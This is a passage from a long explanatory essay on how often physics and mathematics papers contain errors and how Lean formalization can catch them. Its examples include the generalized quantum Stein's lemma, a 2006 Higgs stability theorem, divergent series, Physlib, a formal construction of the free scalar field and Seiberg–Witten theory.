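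Because of this history, Meiburg, Lessa and Soldati chose to formalize the lemma in *A Formalization of the Generalized Quantum Stein's Lemma in Lean* (2025). They followed Hayashi and Yamasaki's proof because Lami's uses infinite-dimensional spaces, which Lean's library covers less well. By October 2025 they had formalized Hayashi and Yamasaki's own arguments but still assumed a few standard facts, including the data processing inequality, which implies that no physical operation makes two states easier to distinguish. According to the project page, *Quantum Information in Lean*, the last of these facts had been proved by April 2026. *Lean-Quantum* (Kasaura, Tsukamoto and colleagues, including Yamasaki, 2026) describes a Lean proof of the inequality and calls it the last missing component.

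The corrected proof was sound apart from a few imprecisions. Relative entropy can be infinite, but at one point Hayashi and Yamasaki subtract one relative entropy from another and cancel terms as if both were finite. Lean does not allow this, because infinity minus infinity has no definite value. Meiburg and colleagues rearranged the step to use only sums.

Another step shrinks the gap between two quantities by a fixed factor and repeats until the gap is as small as desired. The written proof starts from "any sequence" of states, but repeated shrinking leaves an infinite gap infinite. The formal proof must therefore first show that a sequence with a finite gap exists, which is easy. Elsewhere the paper justifies a correct claim with an assumption the claim does not need.

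Meiburg and colleagues found the problem with infinities only because of how they had defined relative entropy. Lean's libraries often assign an undefined expression a conventional value, such as zero for division by zero. If they had set infinite relative entropies to zero, Meiburg and colleagues would have missed the faulty subtraction. So two careful formalizations of the same paper can reveal different numbers of errors.

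This is one success alongside the Bath failure, but neither paper was chosen at random. Hayashi and Yamasaki wrote theirs after one published proof and one attempted repair had failed, so they had good reason to be careful.

### Errors found by formalizing mathematics

Mathematicians have more experience with such errors. The one that surfaced in 2024 during the Fermat project was in an old proof, and they were able to repair it. In *Beyond the Library* (2026), an AI system formalized the two main theorems of a paper from STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. It found that a lemma in the published proof is false and produced a counterexample that Lean checked. The proof fails as written, though the theorem may still be true.

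Some authors have begun to check their own work. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a system for doing so, which its developers tried on their own papers. In one, on optimal transport, the system proved all 12 results as printed. In another, on neural causal models, it proved 20 of 29 and refuted two that could not be repaired, neither of them a main result. A quoted error rate needs to state its unit, because the rate of irreparable errors here is one in two by paper, two in 41 (about 5%) by result, and zero by main result.

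Published errata and retractions are easier to count, but they include only errors that someone noticed and chose to report. *EconCSLib* (2026), a project to formalize papers in economics and computation, exposed underspecified steps in a proof sketch, although Lean could prove the same bound another way. Many authors who find such a problem, or an error that an extra assumption would fix, probably don't submit an erratum, and the project report raises the question of whether they should.

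Papers can be retracted quickly when many people are reading them. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, reports that three of the papers without code, just under 1% of that group, had been retracted by mid-November because of a sign error. This is a minimum error rate, after about a month, for AI-written work that had attracted unusual attention.

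None of these figures carries over to physics. A formal check covers most of a mathematics paper, which consists largely of theorems and proofs, but it would cover much less of a typical physics paper. Physics referees rarely expect a complete proof, which should make gaps more common. But physicists often have an experiment, a simulation or a solved special case to compare with, so a conclusion may well be right even when the argument for it is not. There is no good evidence on which effect is larger.

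### Sorting errors by consequence

A single total would mix errors of very different importance. A rough scale has four levels:

| Consequence | Examples |
|---|---|
| Misprint | The apparent sign error in the field values printed in the Bath preprint |
| Gap that can be repaired | The subtracted infinities in Hayashi and Yamasaki's proof; the old proof behind the Fermat project |
| False statement with little effect | The 2006 stability theorem; the two refuted results in *PaperFormalizer* |
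| False conclusion that others relied on | The "miracle move" in the quantum Prisoner's Dilemma |

The Stein's lemma error is hard to classify. In 2022 nobody knew whether it was a repairable gap or a false conclusion, and by late 2024 it had turned out to be repairable. It still did more harm than the 2006 Higgs error, because several well-known results depended on the lemma, which had no valid proof for two years. The Higgs theorem is false, but few people needed the part that fails. A useful count of errors would therefore record separately how wrong a statement is and how much other work depends on it.

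Even specialists can miss the more important of two errors. A mathematician who posts as theHigherGeometer (2026) received a counterexample to a lemma in a paper they had coauthored. The main theorem of that section did not need the lemma. But the paper had also misdescribed a key definition earlier on, an error that affects every later statement. The referee and the person who sent the counterexample had apparently both overlooked it. The mathematician believes it can be fixed.

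### What a fair estimate would need

A fair estimate would start with a random sample from a clearly defined group, such as all papers in one journal over five years that state a theorem or a necessary and sufficient condition. If the true rate were 5%, a sample of about 200 papers would estimate it to within three percentage points. If all the papers in a smaller sample of 60 passed, a rate above 5% would be unlikely.

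Existing collections of formalized papers cannot replace a survey of physics papers. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers* is a growing catalog of papers that AI has formalized, but they come from mathematics and computer science. The catalog also holds formalizations that Lean has accepted, while a survey would most need the papers on which formalization failed.

The survey would also need rules, fixed in advance, for how long a formalizer should keep trying and which steps of a paper must be included. Some attempts would end with neither a proof nor a counterexample, and those papers should stay in the count as unresolved. Dropping them would bias the sample toward subjects that the library already covers well, and treating them as passes would hide errors.

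Formalizers would also have to follow the written argument, or they could count a faulty paper as sound. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) points out that an AI system can reach the stated theorem by a different route, in which case passing Lean's check does not show that the original proof was correct. A formalizer may also turn a doubtful step into an assumption, which *AxQM* (2026), a benchmark in quantum mechanics, lists among the mistakes that Lean's kernel cannot catch.

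A paper can also be wrongly blamed for an error in its translation into formal language. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of open problems written in Lean, has a workable classification that separates misuse of Lean and misreadings of the source from unstated conventions in the source, typos introduced through repetition, and mathematical errors. Only the typos and mathematical errors are errors in the literature, and they differ greatly in importance. Language models, as used in *To Err Is Human* (2025), can search far more papers for errors than formalization can, but without a formal proof each reported error must be checked separately.

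To judge the consequences, someone would then have to read the papers that build on each false statement. This is slow but feasible. When the gap in Stein's lemma came to light, the review article *Catalysis of entanglement and other quantum resources* (2022) checked every publication it had cited and concluded that the gap affected none of the results it presented.

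## Why has theoretical physics not worked to mathematicians' standard of proof?

Nobody knows how many theoretical physics papers contain errors like the one from 2006, partly because physicists rarely expect a complete proof from each other. They have some good reasons. Several central objects in physics had no full mathematical definition until recently, and some may still lack one. The usual way to calculate with them produces divergent series. Physicists can also test a result without proving it, and they get more recognition for a new idea than for a rigorous treatment of an old one. These reasons help explain the general practice much better than they explain the 2006 error.

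### Objects without a definition

A proof has to start from definitions, but physicists have used the path integral for decades without a full definition of it. Richard Feynman developed it in the 1940s. To find the probability that a particle goes from A to B, a physicist adds up a contribution from every path between them, however roundabout. Each path contributes e^(iS/ħ), a complex number of size 1. Here S is the action, which depends on the particle's speed and potential energy along the way, and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. The contributions of neighboring paths mostly cancel, except near the path that classical mechanics predicts.

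For one particle, a physicist can divide the journey into N short steps, integrate over the particle's position at each step, and let N grow. A field is harder because each "path" is a whole history of the field, with a value at every point of space and time, so the integral has infinitely many variables. Ordinary integration relies on a notion of volume that stays the same when a region moves, and no useful one exists in infinitely many dimensions. A ball of radius 1 there has room for infinitely many separate balls of radius ¼, one along each axis. If these all have the same positive volume, the large ball has infinite volume, and if they all have volume zero, so does every other region.

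Physicists get around this by replacing space and time with a finite grid of points, called a lattice. The integral then has finitely many variables, and a computer can estimate it. As the grid spacing shrinks, physicists have to readjust the theory's parameters, or the results become infinite. The mathematical problem is to show that the results approach a definite limit as the spacing goes to zero, and that particles in the limiting theory still interact.

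Mathematical physicists solved this problem for some theories in two and three spacetime dimensions, mostly in the 1970s. The four dimensions of our world have been much harder. Michael Aizenman and Hugo Duminil-Copin proved in 2021 that the usual lattice construction of the simplest four-dimensional candidate, a single field with a quartic term like the one in the Higgs potential, leads only to a free field. Woit takes such proofs to rule out interacting theories of this type in four or more dimensions. In the comments under *Formalization of QFT?*, the mathematician Arnold Neumaier objected that the proofs rule out only one method of construction, since nobody has shown that a field theory must come from a lattice.

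Woit points out that there is no accepted definition of a quantum field theory. Mathematical physicists have proposed several sets of axioms. Erhard Seiler, who has worked on the problem since at least the early 1980s, commented that neither of the two best-known sets fully suits gauge theories, the class that includes the theories of the nuclear forces.

The most important gauge theories are Yang–Mills theories, a type that Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote down in 1954 and that now describes every known force except gravity. Chevyrev (2022) still listed their rigorous quantization as an important unsolved problem. In autumn 2026 an internal OpenAI model proved in Lean that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists. OpenAI took the result to the Nobel laureate David Gross, who formed a committee of five to examine it. In November, Douglas and colleagues were comparing the Lean definitions with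 the standard ones in physics and mathematics. On 25 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported in the statement *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. They devised stronger tests, which the proof passed.

That check concerned pure Yang–Mills theory, which has force-carrying particles but no matter. The Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics' *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group* describes a broader result that also covers quantum chromodynamics, the theory of quarks and gluons, and completions of the Standard Model. The committee released the rest of OpenAI's material on 25 November, marked as unassessed. The existence proof does not settle another part of the Millennium Prize problem, which is to prove that the massless gluons of Yang–Mills theory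 combine into particles with mass.

The lack of definitions was a real obstacle for a long time, and it is now shrinking quickly. It probably held physicists back less than one might think. 4gravitons' *Yang-Mills Exists*, a post from early November, notes that physicists had well-tested approximations and simulations, and that nobody doubted the theory in the everyday sense. The obstacle also never affected all of physics. Much of quantum information theory, for example, deals with finite matrices, which have been well defined since the nineteenth century.

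### Accurate numbers from divergent series

Even in a well-defined theory, physicists can rarely calculate a quantity exactly. They usually write it as a power series in a small number that measures the strength of a force, and work out the first few terms. Many of these series diverge, which sounds fatal but often isn't. A simple example is

1 − g + 2g² − 6g³ + 24g⁴ − …

in which the term of order n is (−1)ⁿ n! gⁿ. Each term is ng times the size of the one before, so however small g is, the terms eventually grow. At g = 0.1 they shrink until n = 9, stay the same size at n = 10, and grow from then on.

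| Last term included (n) | Size of that term | Sum so far |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.0012 | 0.9152 |
| 9 | 0.00036 | 0.91546 |
| 10 | 0.00036 | 0.91582 |
| 15 | 0.0013 | 0.91484 |
| 20 | 0.024 | 0.93194 |
| 25 | 1.55 | −0.196 |

The series represents the integral

F(g) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−t)/(1 + gt) dt

which equals about 0.9156 at g = 0.1. Someone who stops near n = 10 is off by only 0.0002, while someone who carries on to n = 25 gets the wrong sign.

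To see the connection, write n! as the integral of tⁿe^(−t) from zero to infinity. If one adds up the series inside the integral, the terms (−gt)ⁿ sum to 1/(1 + gt), which gives F. But that sum converges only when gt is less than 1, and t runs to infinity, so exchanging the sum and the integral isn't legitimate. It becomes legitimate if one stops after N terms and keeps the remainder:

1/(1 + gt) = 1 − gt + … + (−gt)^(N−1) + (−gt)^N/(1 + gt)

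The error from stopping is the integral of e^(−t) times the last piece, and it is at most N! g^N, the size of the first term left out. At g = 0.1, stopping at n = 9 or 10 therefore keeps the error below 0.0004.

This is a complete proof, so divergence by itself does not prevent rigor. Henri Poincaré worked out a theory of such series in 1886. In particle physics, theorists usually have the series but nothing like F to compare it with, so they cannot prove a bound on the error. The second obstacle is therefore mostly a result of the first, the lack of a full definition. Where mathematical physicists did have a full definition, they made progress. In 1965 Arthur Jaffe proved that the series diverges for a simple interacting theory in two dimensions. Ten years later Jean-Pierre Eckmann, Jacques Magnen and Roland Sénéor proved that, for weak interactions, the series still determines the theory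 exactly.

Freeman Dyson gave the classic argument for divergence in 1952. In quantum electrodynamics (QED), the theory of light and electrons, the small number is α, about 1/137, which is proportional to the square of the electron's charge. If the series converged for some positive α, it would also converge for small negative values. But if α were negative, like charges would attract. Pairs of electrons and positrons could then form out of empty space, and the electrons could gather in one place and the positrons in another. For N pairs, the energy released by attraction grows like N², faster than the energy needed to create them, so with enough pairs the total energy would fall below that of empty space and keep falling as more formed. So no sensible theory exists for negative α, and the series cannot converge. The function F has a similar problem, because for negative g its denominator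 vanishes at t = −1/g.

Dyson's conclusion depends on an energy with no lower limit, the same defect as in the unstable Higgs potential. He reached it by a physical argument rather than a proof, but physicists accepted it anyway and kept using the series. If the QED series behaved like the example with g = 1/137, its terms would shrink until about order 137, and the smallest would be around 10⁻⁵⁸. Theorists have calculated the electron's magnetism to fifth order in α, and the result agrees with experiment to about one part in a trillion. This agreement gives physicists little practical reason to wait for a theorem.

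### Checks other than proof

Experiment can prompt physicists to look for a mistake, though it does not catch every one. In 1950 Robert Karplus and Norman Kroll calculated the second-order term in the electron's magnetic moment and got a coefficient of about −2.97. A new measurement in 1956 disagreed with the resulting prediction. In 1957 André Petermann and Charles Sommerfield independently found the correct coefficient, about −0.33. The error had changed the predicted magnetic moment by only 14 parts in a million.

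Physicists can also check a result without a laboratory. The two sides of an equation must have the same units, which alone shows that the period of a pendulum with small swings cannot depend on its mass. A new formula should agree with an old one in the cases the old one covers, as Einstein's formula for kinetic energy agrees with Newton's at low speeds. The result should also be consistent with the symmetries of the problem, and a second derivation by a different route should give the same answer.

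A paper from February 2026 shows how physicists combine these. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had conjectured a formula for the scattering of gluons, and an internal model had proved it in ordinary mathematical language. In the Zulip Chat Archive (2026), a record of discussions among Lean users, David Michael Roberts quotes the physicists' account of their checks. They verified the formula by hand with a recursion, which builds the answer for many gluons from the answers for fewer. They also confirmed that it behaves correctly when one gluon's energy goes to zero, stays the same when the gluons' labels rotate in order, and satisfies two other known identities. None of these properties is obvious from the formula, so a wrong formula would very likely have failed at least one check.

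Such checks are good at catching a wrong formula, because most mistakes in a formula affect nearly every case. They are much worse at catching a false claim about all cases, and they miss a faulty derivation that gives the right answer, though these limits are acceptable for many purposes.

Experiment is the most important check in physics, but it can't yet decide between theories of quantum gravity. 4gravitons observes that many of the disputes about these theories are mathematical. For instance, string theorists believe that the different versions of string theory all belong to a single theory, and others don't. If these theories had agreed axioms, a proof might settle such a question.

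### Short papers and credit for ideas

Physicists also have professional reasons to leave things out. Samuel Goudsmit founded *Physical Review Letters* in 1958 and limited the length of papers so that urgent results could be published quickly. The journal became prestigious, so physicists began to send it work that was not urgent. The limit is now 3,750 words, and 4gravitons explains that authors meet it by cutting details, which they often save for a longer paper in a less renowned journal. Theory papers in general give a tidy version of the argument and do not record how the authors reached a result or who did what.

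Yang's account of the 1954 paper illustrates what physicists value. DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026), a column in the Chinese press, retells it from a 2019 interview. Yang and Mills knew that their theory seemed to require a charged particle with no mass, which does not exist in nature. They published anyway, first because the theory was "very very beautiful", and also because field theory had succeeded remarkably despite its infinities and its lack of a precise mathematical description, so it might later solve this problem too. A stricter standard would have delayed one of the most successful ideas in modern physics. Wolfgang Pauli, who had found similar results earlier, could not accept the massless particles and did not publish.

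Researchers had little incentive to make an idea rigorous even after it had proved successful. According to 4gravitons, few people tried to do this for Yang–Mills theory, because most physicists knew too little mathematics, most mathematicians knew too little physics, and the problem was too difficult and not urgent enough to build a career on. By the time mathematicians had established a result, physicists had usually moved on to something else. The post adds that AI has changed this, because mathematics is "no longer slow".

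These reasons explain why physicists omit proofs, but they do less to justify the omission. A length limit does not prevent anyone from posting a full proof elsewhere. And if the reward goes to whoever announces a result, other people have little reason to check it.

### Jaffe and Quinn's proposal

Jaffe, who served on the Yang–Mills committee in 2026, had raised this problem more than thirty years earlier. In *Theoretical Mathematics* (1993), he and the mathematician Frank Quinn discussed what happens when physicists' habits spread to mathematics, where string theorists and others had begun to make striking claims without proofs. They argued that theoretical physicists can safely speculate because experimenters eventually test their proposals. Mathematicians rely on proof instead, so without proof, nothing corrects their speculation.

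They accepted speculation as long as authors labeled it, for example by writing "conjecture" instead of "theorem", and left a major share of the credit for those who later supplied a proof. Otherwise, they warned, a famous mathematician could claim a large result while only hinting at the argument. Others would not know which parts were safe to use, and would gain little by completing the proof. One of their examples was William Thurston's work on the geometry of three-dimensional spaces.

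The *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society*, which had published the proposal, printed more than a dozen replies in 1994. Michael Atiyah agreed that mathematicians should distinguish proved results from heuristic ones, but he found the proposal's tone authoritarian and thought its rules would condemn mathematics to "an arthritic old age". He wanted room for a more "buccaneering" style because new ideas are often dubious at first. Saunders Mac Lane was stricter, insisting that mathematics rests on proof.

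Atiyah could have cited a recent success. In 1991 physicists used string theory to predict how many curves of a certain kind lie on a particular six-dimensional space. For curves of degree three, they got 317,206,375. Two mathematicians, Geir Ellingsrud and Stein Arild Strømme, had calculated the same number by a rigorous method and got 2,682,549,425. The physicists' speculative argument helped them find a mistake in their computer program, and their corrected result matched the physicists' number.

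Thurston replied in a separate essay, *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*. He thought the real question was how mathematicians advance human understanding, and that proving theorems is only part of this. Early in his career he had proved results about structures called foliations so quickly, and written them up so densely, that other people left the field. In his later work he tried to teach others how to think about the subject. He held that mathematics is reliable mainly because people think critically about ideas, not because they check formal steps. He thought formal proofs were out of reach for the time being and mostly irrelevant. But he noted that mathematicians demand a far lower standard of correctness from a proof than a computer program needs to run at all.

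Later events partly support both sides. Grigori Perelman proved Thurston's main conjecture in 2002 and 2003, so the conjecture was not a dead end. A critical reader, not a computer, noticed the gap in the generalized quantum Stein's lemma, much as Thurston would have expected. But finding that gap took over a decade, and critical readers never caught the error in the Higgs theorem. Jaffe and Quinn's labels would not have revealed that error either, because Maniatis and colleagues believed they had a proof and would have honestly called the result a theorem.

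### Is rigor necessary?

Many arguments in physics use concepts that have no definition by mathematicians' standards, and careless use of these concepts can lead to contradictions. In *Is Mathematical Rigor Necessary in Physics?* (2003), the philosopher Kevin Davey argues that physicists may use them anyway, as long as they restrict the kinds of argument in which the concepts appear. Physicists can sometimes justify these restrictions, so they need not be arbitrary.

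The Dirac delta function is a standard example. It is supposed to be zero everywhere except at one point, yet have an area of 1 under its graph, which is impossible for an ordinary function. Physicists used it successfully for years by mostly keeping it inside integrals, where it picks out the value of another function at that point. Its square has no general meaning, but when one appears in the calculation of how fast a quantum system changes state, physicists have a physical reason for treating one of the two factors as the total time of the process. Around 1950 Laurent Schwartz published a theory that made the ordinary uses rigorous, and physicists hardly had to change what they did.

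This describes well how physicists avoid trouble, and it suggests that "rigorous or not" is too coarse a distinction. A physicist can reason reliably with an undefined object if the community knows which steps are safe. This knowledge works well in familiar calculations, but because it comes from experience and is mostly unwritten, someone who applies a familiar step to a new problem may not notice that the reason for trusting it no longer holds.

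### Applying the reasons to the 2006 paper

None of this does much to excuse the Higgs theorem. The theorem concerns the classical potential, a polynomial in a few real variables, so it avoids the difficulties about path integrals that a full quantum theory with two Higgs doublets would raise. Every object in it has a textbook definition. Alfred Tarski described a procedure in 1948 that decides any statement about real numbers built from polynomial equations and inequalities with "and", "or", "not", "there is" and "for every". The claim that condition C is equivalent to stability has this form. The question is therefore about as well defined as any in physics, although the procedure is far too slow to be practical with this many variables.

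There is no divergent series to truncate either, because the potential stops at the fourth power of the fields and the paper leaves out quantum corrections.

Experiments could not have helped either. The model is hypothetical, since nobody has found a second Higgs doublet. The theorem also fails only on a boundary of the parameters. Even if someone found a second doublet, measurements could not show that the parameters lie exactly on that boundary, because every measurement has some uncertainty.

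The theorem would also have passed all the other informal checks. Condition C compares J₂ and J₄ only with zero, so its units are consistent. It treats all directions alike, so it gives the same answer however a physicist relabels or mixes the two doublets. If one doublet is absent, only one direction remains, and the condition reduces to the correct test for the Standard Model. If the quadratic terms are absent, it correctly requires that J₄ never be negative. A second derivation might have exposed the error, unless its author also treated the directions one at a time.

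The remaining explanation is the habits of publication. The length limit doesn't explain the gap, since the article ran to 19 pages in a journal that publishes long papers, and a proof for the cases where the theorem holds would have added little. The gap was left because the step looked like one that physicists take all the time. Exchanging the order of two operations, such as a sum and an integral, or "there is" and "for every", is usually harmless in physics, and few referees would ask for a justification. Here it was the one step that needed a proof, and a mathematician could have proved or refuted it in 2006 with pen and paper.

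## How can a physics argument be written for a proof checker?

The 2006 theorem starts from an explicit formula, the potential, but most physics papers have no such obvious starting point. They mix definitions, assumptions, calculations and interpretation. *The Future of AI-assisted Physics* (Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith, 2026) says that the hardest part is often working out exactly what to formalize.

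Lean accepts any starting point, so the formalizer has to choose one. Physicists have tried starting from a formula that the community already accepts, from mathematics alone, and from a list of physical claims that nobody can yet prove. The choice affects which mistakes Lean could catch in a paper and what a reader would still have to take on trust.

### Starting from an accepted formula

Physlib's rules forbid tying the library to any one set of axioms for physics. A contributor can start with the equations a textbook would start with, prove what follows, and leave someone else to derive those equations from deeper principles. *Formalizing chemical physics using the Lean theorem prover* takes much the same approach to gases on surfaces.

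Tooby-Smith (2025), in *A Perspective on Interactive Theorem Provers in Physics*, uses the Standard Model's Higgs potential as an example. The code defines a potential by two real numbers, the coefficients of the quadratic and quartic terms, and a rule for computing the energy from them. In the notation used earlier, the rule is V = μ|Φ|² + λ|Φ|⁴. The library then proves which field values give the lowest energy when λ is positive. On paper, this follows from completing the square:

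V = λ(|Φ|² + μ/(2λ))² − μ²/(4λ)

If μ is negative, V is lowest where |Φ|² = −μ/(2λ), so the field is nonzero in the vacuum and can give particles mass. If μ is zero or positive, V is lowest where the field is zero. An author who claimed a nonzero vacuum field for every positive λ, without requiring μ to be negative, could not complete the proof in Lean.

But Lean would not check whether the formula for V is the right one. Tooby-Smith suggests deriving it later from the gauge symmetry of the Standard Model, and the pen-and-paper argument is short. A gauge transformation can turn any doublet into any other of the same length, so an energy that these transformations leave unchanged can depend only on |Φ|². Physicists usually also require the energy to be a polynomial of degree at most four in Φ, which leaves only a constant and terms in |Φ|² and |Φ|⁴. Once someone proves this in Lean, the formula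 will no longer be an assumption, and the theorems about its lowest values will not need to change.

Tooby-Smith wants the library to link different versions of a theory with theorems. Electromagnetism, for example, can start from electric and magnetic fields or from a gauge theory. A separate library for each version would be easier to build, but a theorem linking the versions lets physicists use results from one in the other.

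By late 2025 the library covered Maxwell's equations, the quantum harmonic oscillator, the canonical ensemble of statistical mechanics, the tight-binding model of electrons in a crystal, some string theory, and Wick's theorem, which physicists use to expand products of quantum fields. Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, lists a build archive of 174.3 MB for the version of 17 June 2026, up from 171.1 MB two weeks earlier. The size of the compiled files is only a rough guide to how much physics a library contains. Mathlib had 289,120 theorems in September, so physicists can draw on far more formal mathematics than formal physics.

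According to the Physlib project page, the repository now has three parts. Maintainers review the core library closely for readability and reuse. QuantumInfo, formerly a separate quantum information library, still has its own conventions. PhyslibAlpha takes large or AI-generated contributions after a "one-look" review, which checks that the content is mainstream physics, looks reasonable and is in the right place. The maintainers don't promise to repair this code if it breaks. *Lean Census* (2026), a statistical study of AI-generated Lean code, therefore excludes PhyslibAlpha when it measures the library. A paper that relies on a "Physlib definition" should say which part it comes from, because the amount of human checking varies widely between them.

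Many approximations fit this method too. A physicist who drops the quadratic term can add the hypothesis μ = 0, and every result that depends on it then includes that condition. Lean can check those results without a justification for dropping the term. Tooby-Smith similarly argues that although the path integral may lack a rigorous definition, the steps physicists take from a theory's formula to a scattering probability are well defined, so a formalizer can start from those steps.

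Looser approximations are harder to formalize. Tooby-Smith notes that a physicist may replace both 800 and 1200 by 1000 but would hesitate to replace 1200 by 800. If "approximately equal" behaved like ordinary equality, the first two replacements would imply the third. Explicit error bounds avoid this problem. Both numbers are within 200 of 1000, so they are within 400 of each other, and Lean can track how the errors add up. Krippendorf and colleagues recommend such bounds, but physicists rarely write them down, and for many approximations nobody knows them.

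This method would catch invalid steps and missing conditions in a submitted paper, but it does not check whether the starting formula is correct. If the Bath code had left out the λ₅ term of the 2HDM potential, Lean could have accepted correct theorems about the wrong model. A well-designed library reduces this risk somewhat. For example, the state of a quantum bit and the value of the Higgs field at a point are both pairs of complex numbers. If the library makes them separate types, Lean can reject a formula that confuses them.

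### Building the free field from mathematics alone

A formalizer can also construct a physical theory as a mathematical object and prove that it has the required properties. Michael Douglas, Sarah Hoback, Anna Mei and Ron Nissim did this in *Formalization of QFT*, the March 2026 paper behind Woit's blog post. They constructed the simplest quantum field theory, which describes a single free bosonic field with mass m in four-dimensional Euclidean space.

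"Euclidean" means that time has been made imaginary, so that it behaves like a fourth direction of space. The complex factor e^(iS/ħ) in the path integral then becomes e^(−S), in units where ħ is 1. This is a positive weight, so the sum over histories becomes a probability distribution over fields. For the free field,

S = ½ ∫ (|∂φ|² + m²φ²) d⁴x

where ∂φ is the field's rate of change in the four directions. S is quadratic in φ, which makes the distribution Gaussian, and covariances determine a Gaussian with mean zero. The covariance of the field at two points x and y is a function K(x − y), which falls off exponentially at large distances.

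At a single point the variance would be infinite. Mathematicians therefore work with φ(f), the field added up over space with a smooth weight f. Its variance is C(f, f), where

C(f, g) = ∫∫ f(x) K(x − y) g(y) d⁴x d⁴y

and the average of e^(iφ(f)) should be

Z(f) = e^(−C(f, f)/2)

It remains to prove that a probability distribution with these averages exists. Minlos' theorem guarantees one if Z is continuous, equals 1 at f = 0 and meets a positivity condition, provided the space of weights f has a property called nuclearity.

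Douglas and his coauthors then had to prove that this distribution satisfies the Glimm–Jaffe axioms, which James Glimm and Arthur Jaffe set out in a textbook. These axioms define what counts as a quantum field theory, and nobody assumes them in the proof. They demand the following:

- **Analyticity:** Z extends smoothly to combinations of weights with complex coefficients.
- **Regularity:** Z stays below a certain exponential bound that depends on the size of f.
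- **Euclidean invariance:** shifting, rotating or reflecting f leaves Z unchanged.
- **Reflection positivity:** if A depends only on the field at positive times, the average of A times the complex conjugate of its mirror image in time is never negative.
- **Ergodicity:** averaging over a long time gives the same result as averaging over all fields, which ensures a unique vacuum.

Some of these are easy to see for the free field. K depends only on the distance between x and y, so Z has Euclidean invariance. For ergodicity, let g_s be the weight g shifted by a time s. Expanding C gives

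Z(f + g_s) = Z(f) Z(g) e^(−C(f, g_s))

As s grows, C(f, g_s) goes to zero because K falls off with distance. Distant parts of the field therefore become independent, and ergodicity follows.

Reflection positivity matters because without it the theory could have negative probabilities after the return to real time. For waves with momentum p, the covariance between two times separated by s is e^(−ωs)/(2ω), where ω = √(p² + m²). A positive time t and the mirror image −t′ of another positive time are separated by t + t′. Since e^(−ω(t + t′)) = e^(−ωt) e^(−ωt′), the covariance of any combination of positive-time fields with its own mirror image is a squared magnitude times 1/(2ω), which is never negative. The general case follows from this one.

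The formal proof took much more work than this sketch suggests. Its first release assumed Minlos' theorem, the nuclearity of the space of weights and Goursat's theorem from complex analysis. The four authors and other Lean users later proved the first two and avoided the third, so the result now depends only on Lean and Mathlib. Mathlib also influenced the choice of definition, because it covers probability well but had too little about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces for some of the alternatives.

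Lean could check the whole mathematical argument of a submitted paper of this kind, including whether the object exists. That would have been useful in 1973, when Konrad Osterwalder and Robert Schrader published conditions for recovering a real-time theory from a Euclidean one. They had to add a growth condition in 1975. An attempt to formalize the original proof should have failed at the step that needed this condition.

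A reader would still have to trust the definition of a quantum field theory and, in this case, the published proof of the corrected Osterwalder–Schrader theorem. The paper lists formalizing that theorem in Lean as a next milestone. The conditions in the code differ slightly from the textbook's, and the paper explains in prose why they imply the textbook conditions.

Woit objects mainly to the definition. Osterwalder and Schrader wrote their conditions in terms of correlations between field values, without requiring a probability distribution. He says that with these conditions, only positivity needs a real argument for the free field, and that argument is straightforward. Most of the formal work therefore went into a probability framework that suits real scalar fields but not the gauge and matter fields of the Standard Model. Nobody doubted the original proof, and he thinks formalizing it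 does little to help people understand the ideas.

In a reply to the post, Seiler agreed that there is no physical reason to require a probability distribution. The requirement excludes, for example, theories with a nonzero density of matter (more precisely, a finite chemical potential). But he thought Woit had overstated the difficulty with matter fields, which often still lead to positive weights.

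The objection is a fair criticism of the paper's title, since a free field is a very small part of quantum field theory. It is weaker against the paper's stated aim of showing that existing AI tools could help translate a long argument in mathematical physics. Woit also saw no sign that the decades-old attempt to construct Yang–Mills theory by such methods was making progress. OpenAI's existence proof that autumn shows that formal work can produce new results about the theories he cares about, though it does not make the free-field proof more informative about nature.

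### Stating unproved physics as assumptions

For arguments that convince physicists but lack a proof, Douglas proposes listing the physical claims that the argument needs and proving in Lean that the conclusion follows from them. His test case is a 1994 result by Nathan Seiberg and Edward Witten, who worked out exactly how a supersymmetric relative of Yang–Mills theory behaves at low energies. A later calculation by Nikita Nekrasov supports the result using a different method, but as of July 2026 no one could yet derive it rigorously from the full theory.

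The theory has many possible vacua, labeled by a complex number u. In most of them the low-energy force resembles electromagnetism, with a strength given by a complex number τ(u). This description breaks down at u = Λ² and u = −Λ², where Λ sets the energy scale. A magnetic monopole becomes massless at one of these points, and a dyon, which has both electric and magnetic charge, becomes massless at the other.

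Douglas writes the physics as eight postulates, H0 to H7. H1, for instance, requires the imaginary part of τ to be positive, which excludes negative probabilities. Under H2, the low-energy description fails where a charged particle becomes massless. H4 allows physicists to relabel which charges count as electric and which as magnetic.

Lean has two ways to use an unproved claim P in an argument for Q:

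```lean
axiom claim : P
theorem result (h : P) : Q := by ...
```

Declaring P with `axiom` lets every later proof use it without mentioning it. If P is instead a hypothesis, the theorem is only that Q holds if P does, so anyone who reads the statement sees the assumption. Contradictory assumptions make everything provable. As axioms they would compromise every proof that used them, but as hypotheses they would affect only the theorems that include them. Krippendorf and colleagues discourage using `axiom` for physical claims, and Douglas reserves it for mathematics.

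| Part of the argument | Status in the Lean code |
|---|---|
| Physical postulates H0 to H7 | Definitions that theorems use as hypotheses |
| Five classical theorems about elliptic and modular functions | Axioms, because Mathlib lacks them |
| A suitable coupling τ(u) exists on some region | Proved, using one of the five axioms |
| Any other coupling differs only by a relabeling of charges | Proved, using three of the five axioms |
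| The curve behind the solution is singular only at u = Λ² and u = −Λ² | Proved |
| The extension from SU(2) to larger groups SU(N) | Proved from one much larger axiom |

The uniqueness proof shows how the parts fit together. From a precise form of the postulates, Douglas derives the equation

λ(τ(u)) = 2Λ²/(u + Λ²)

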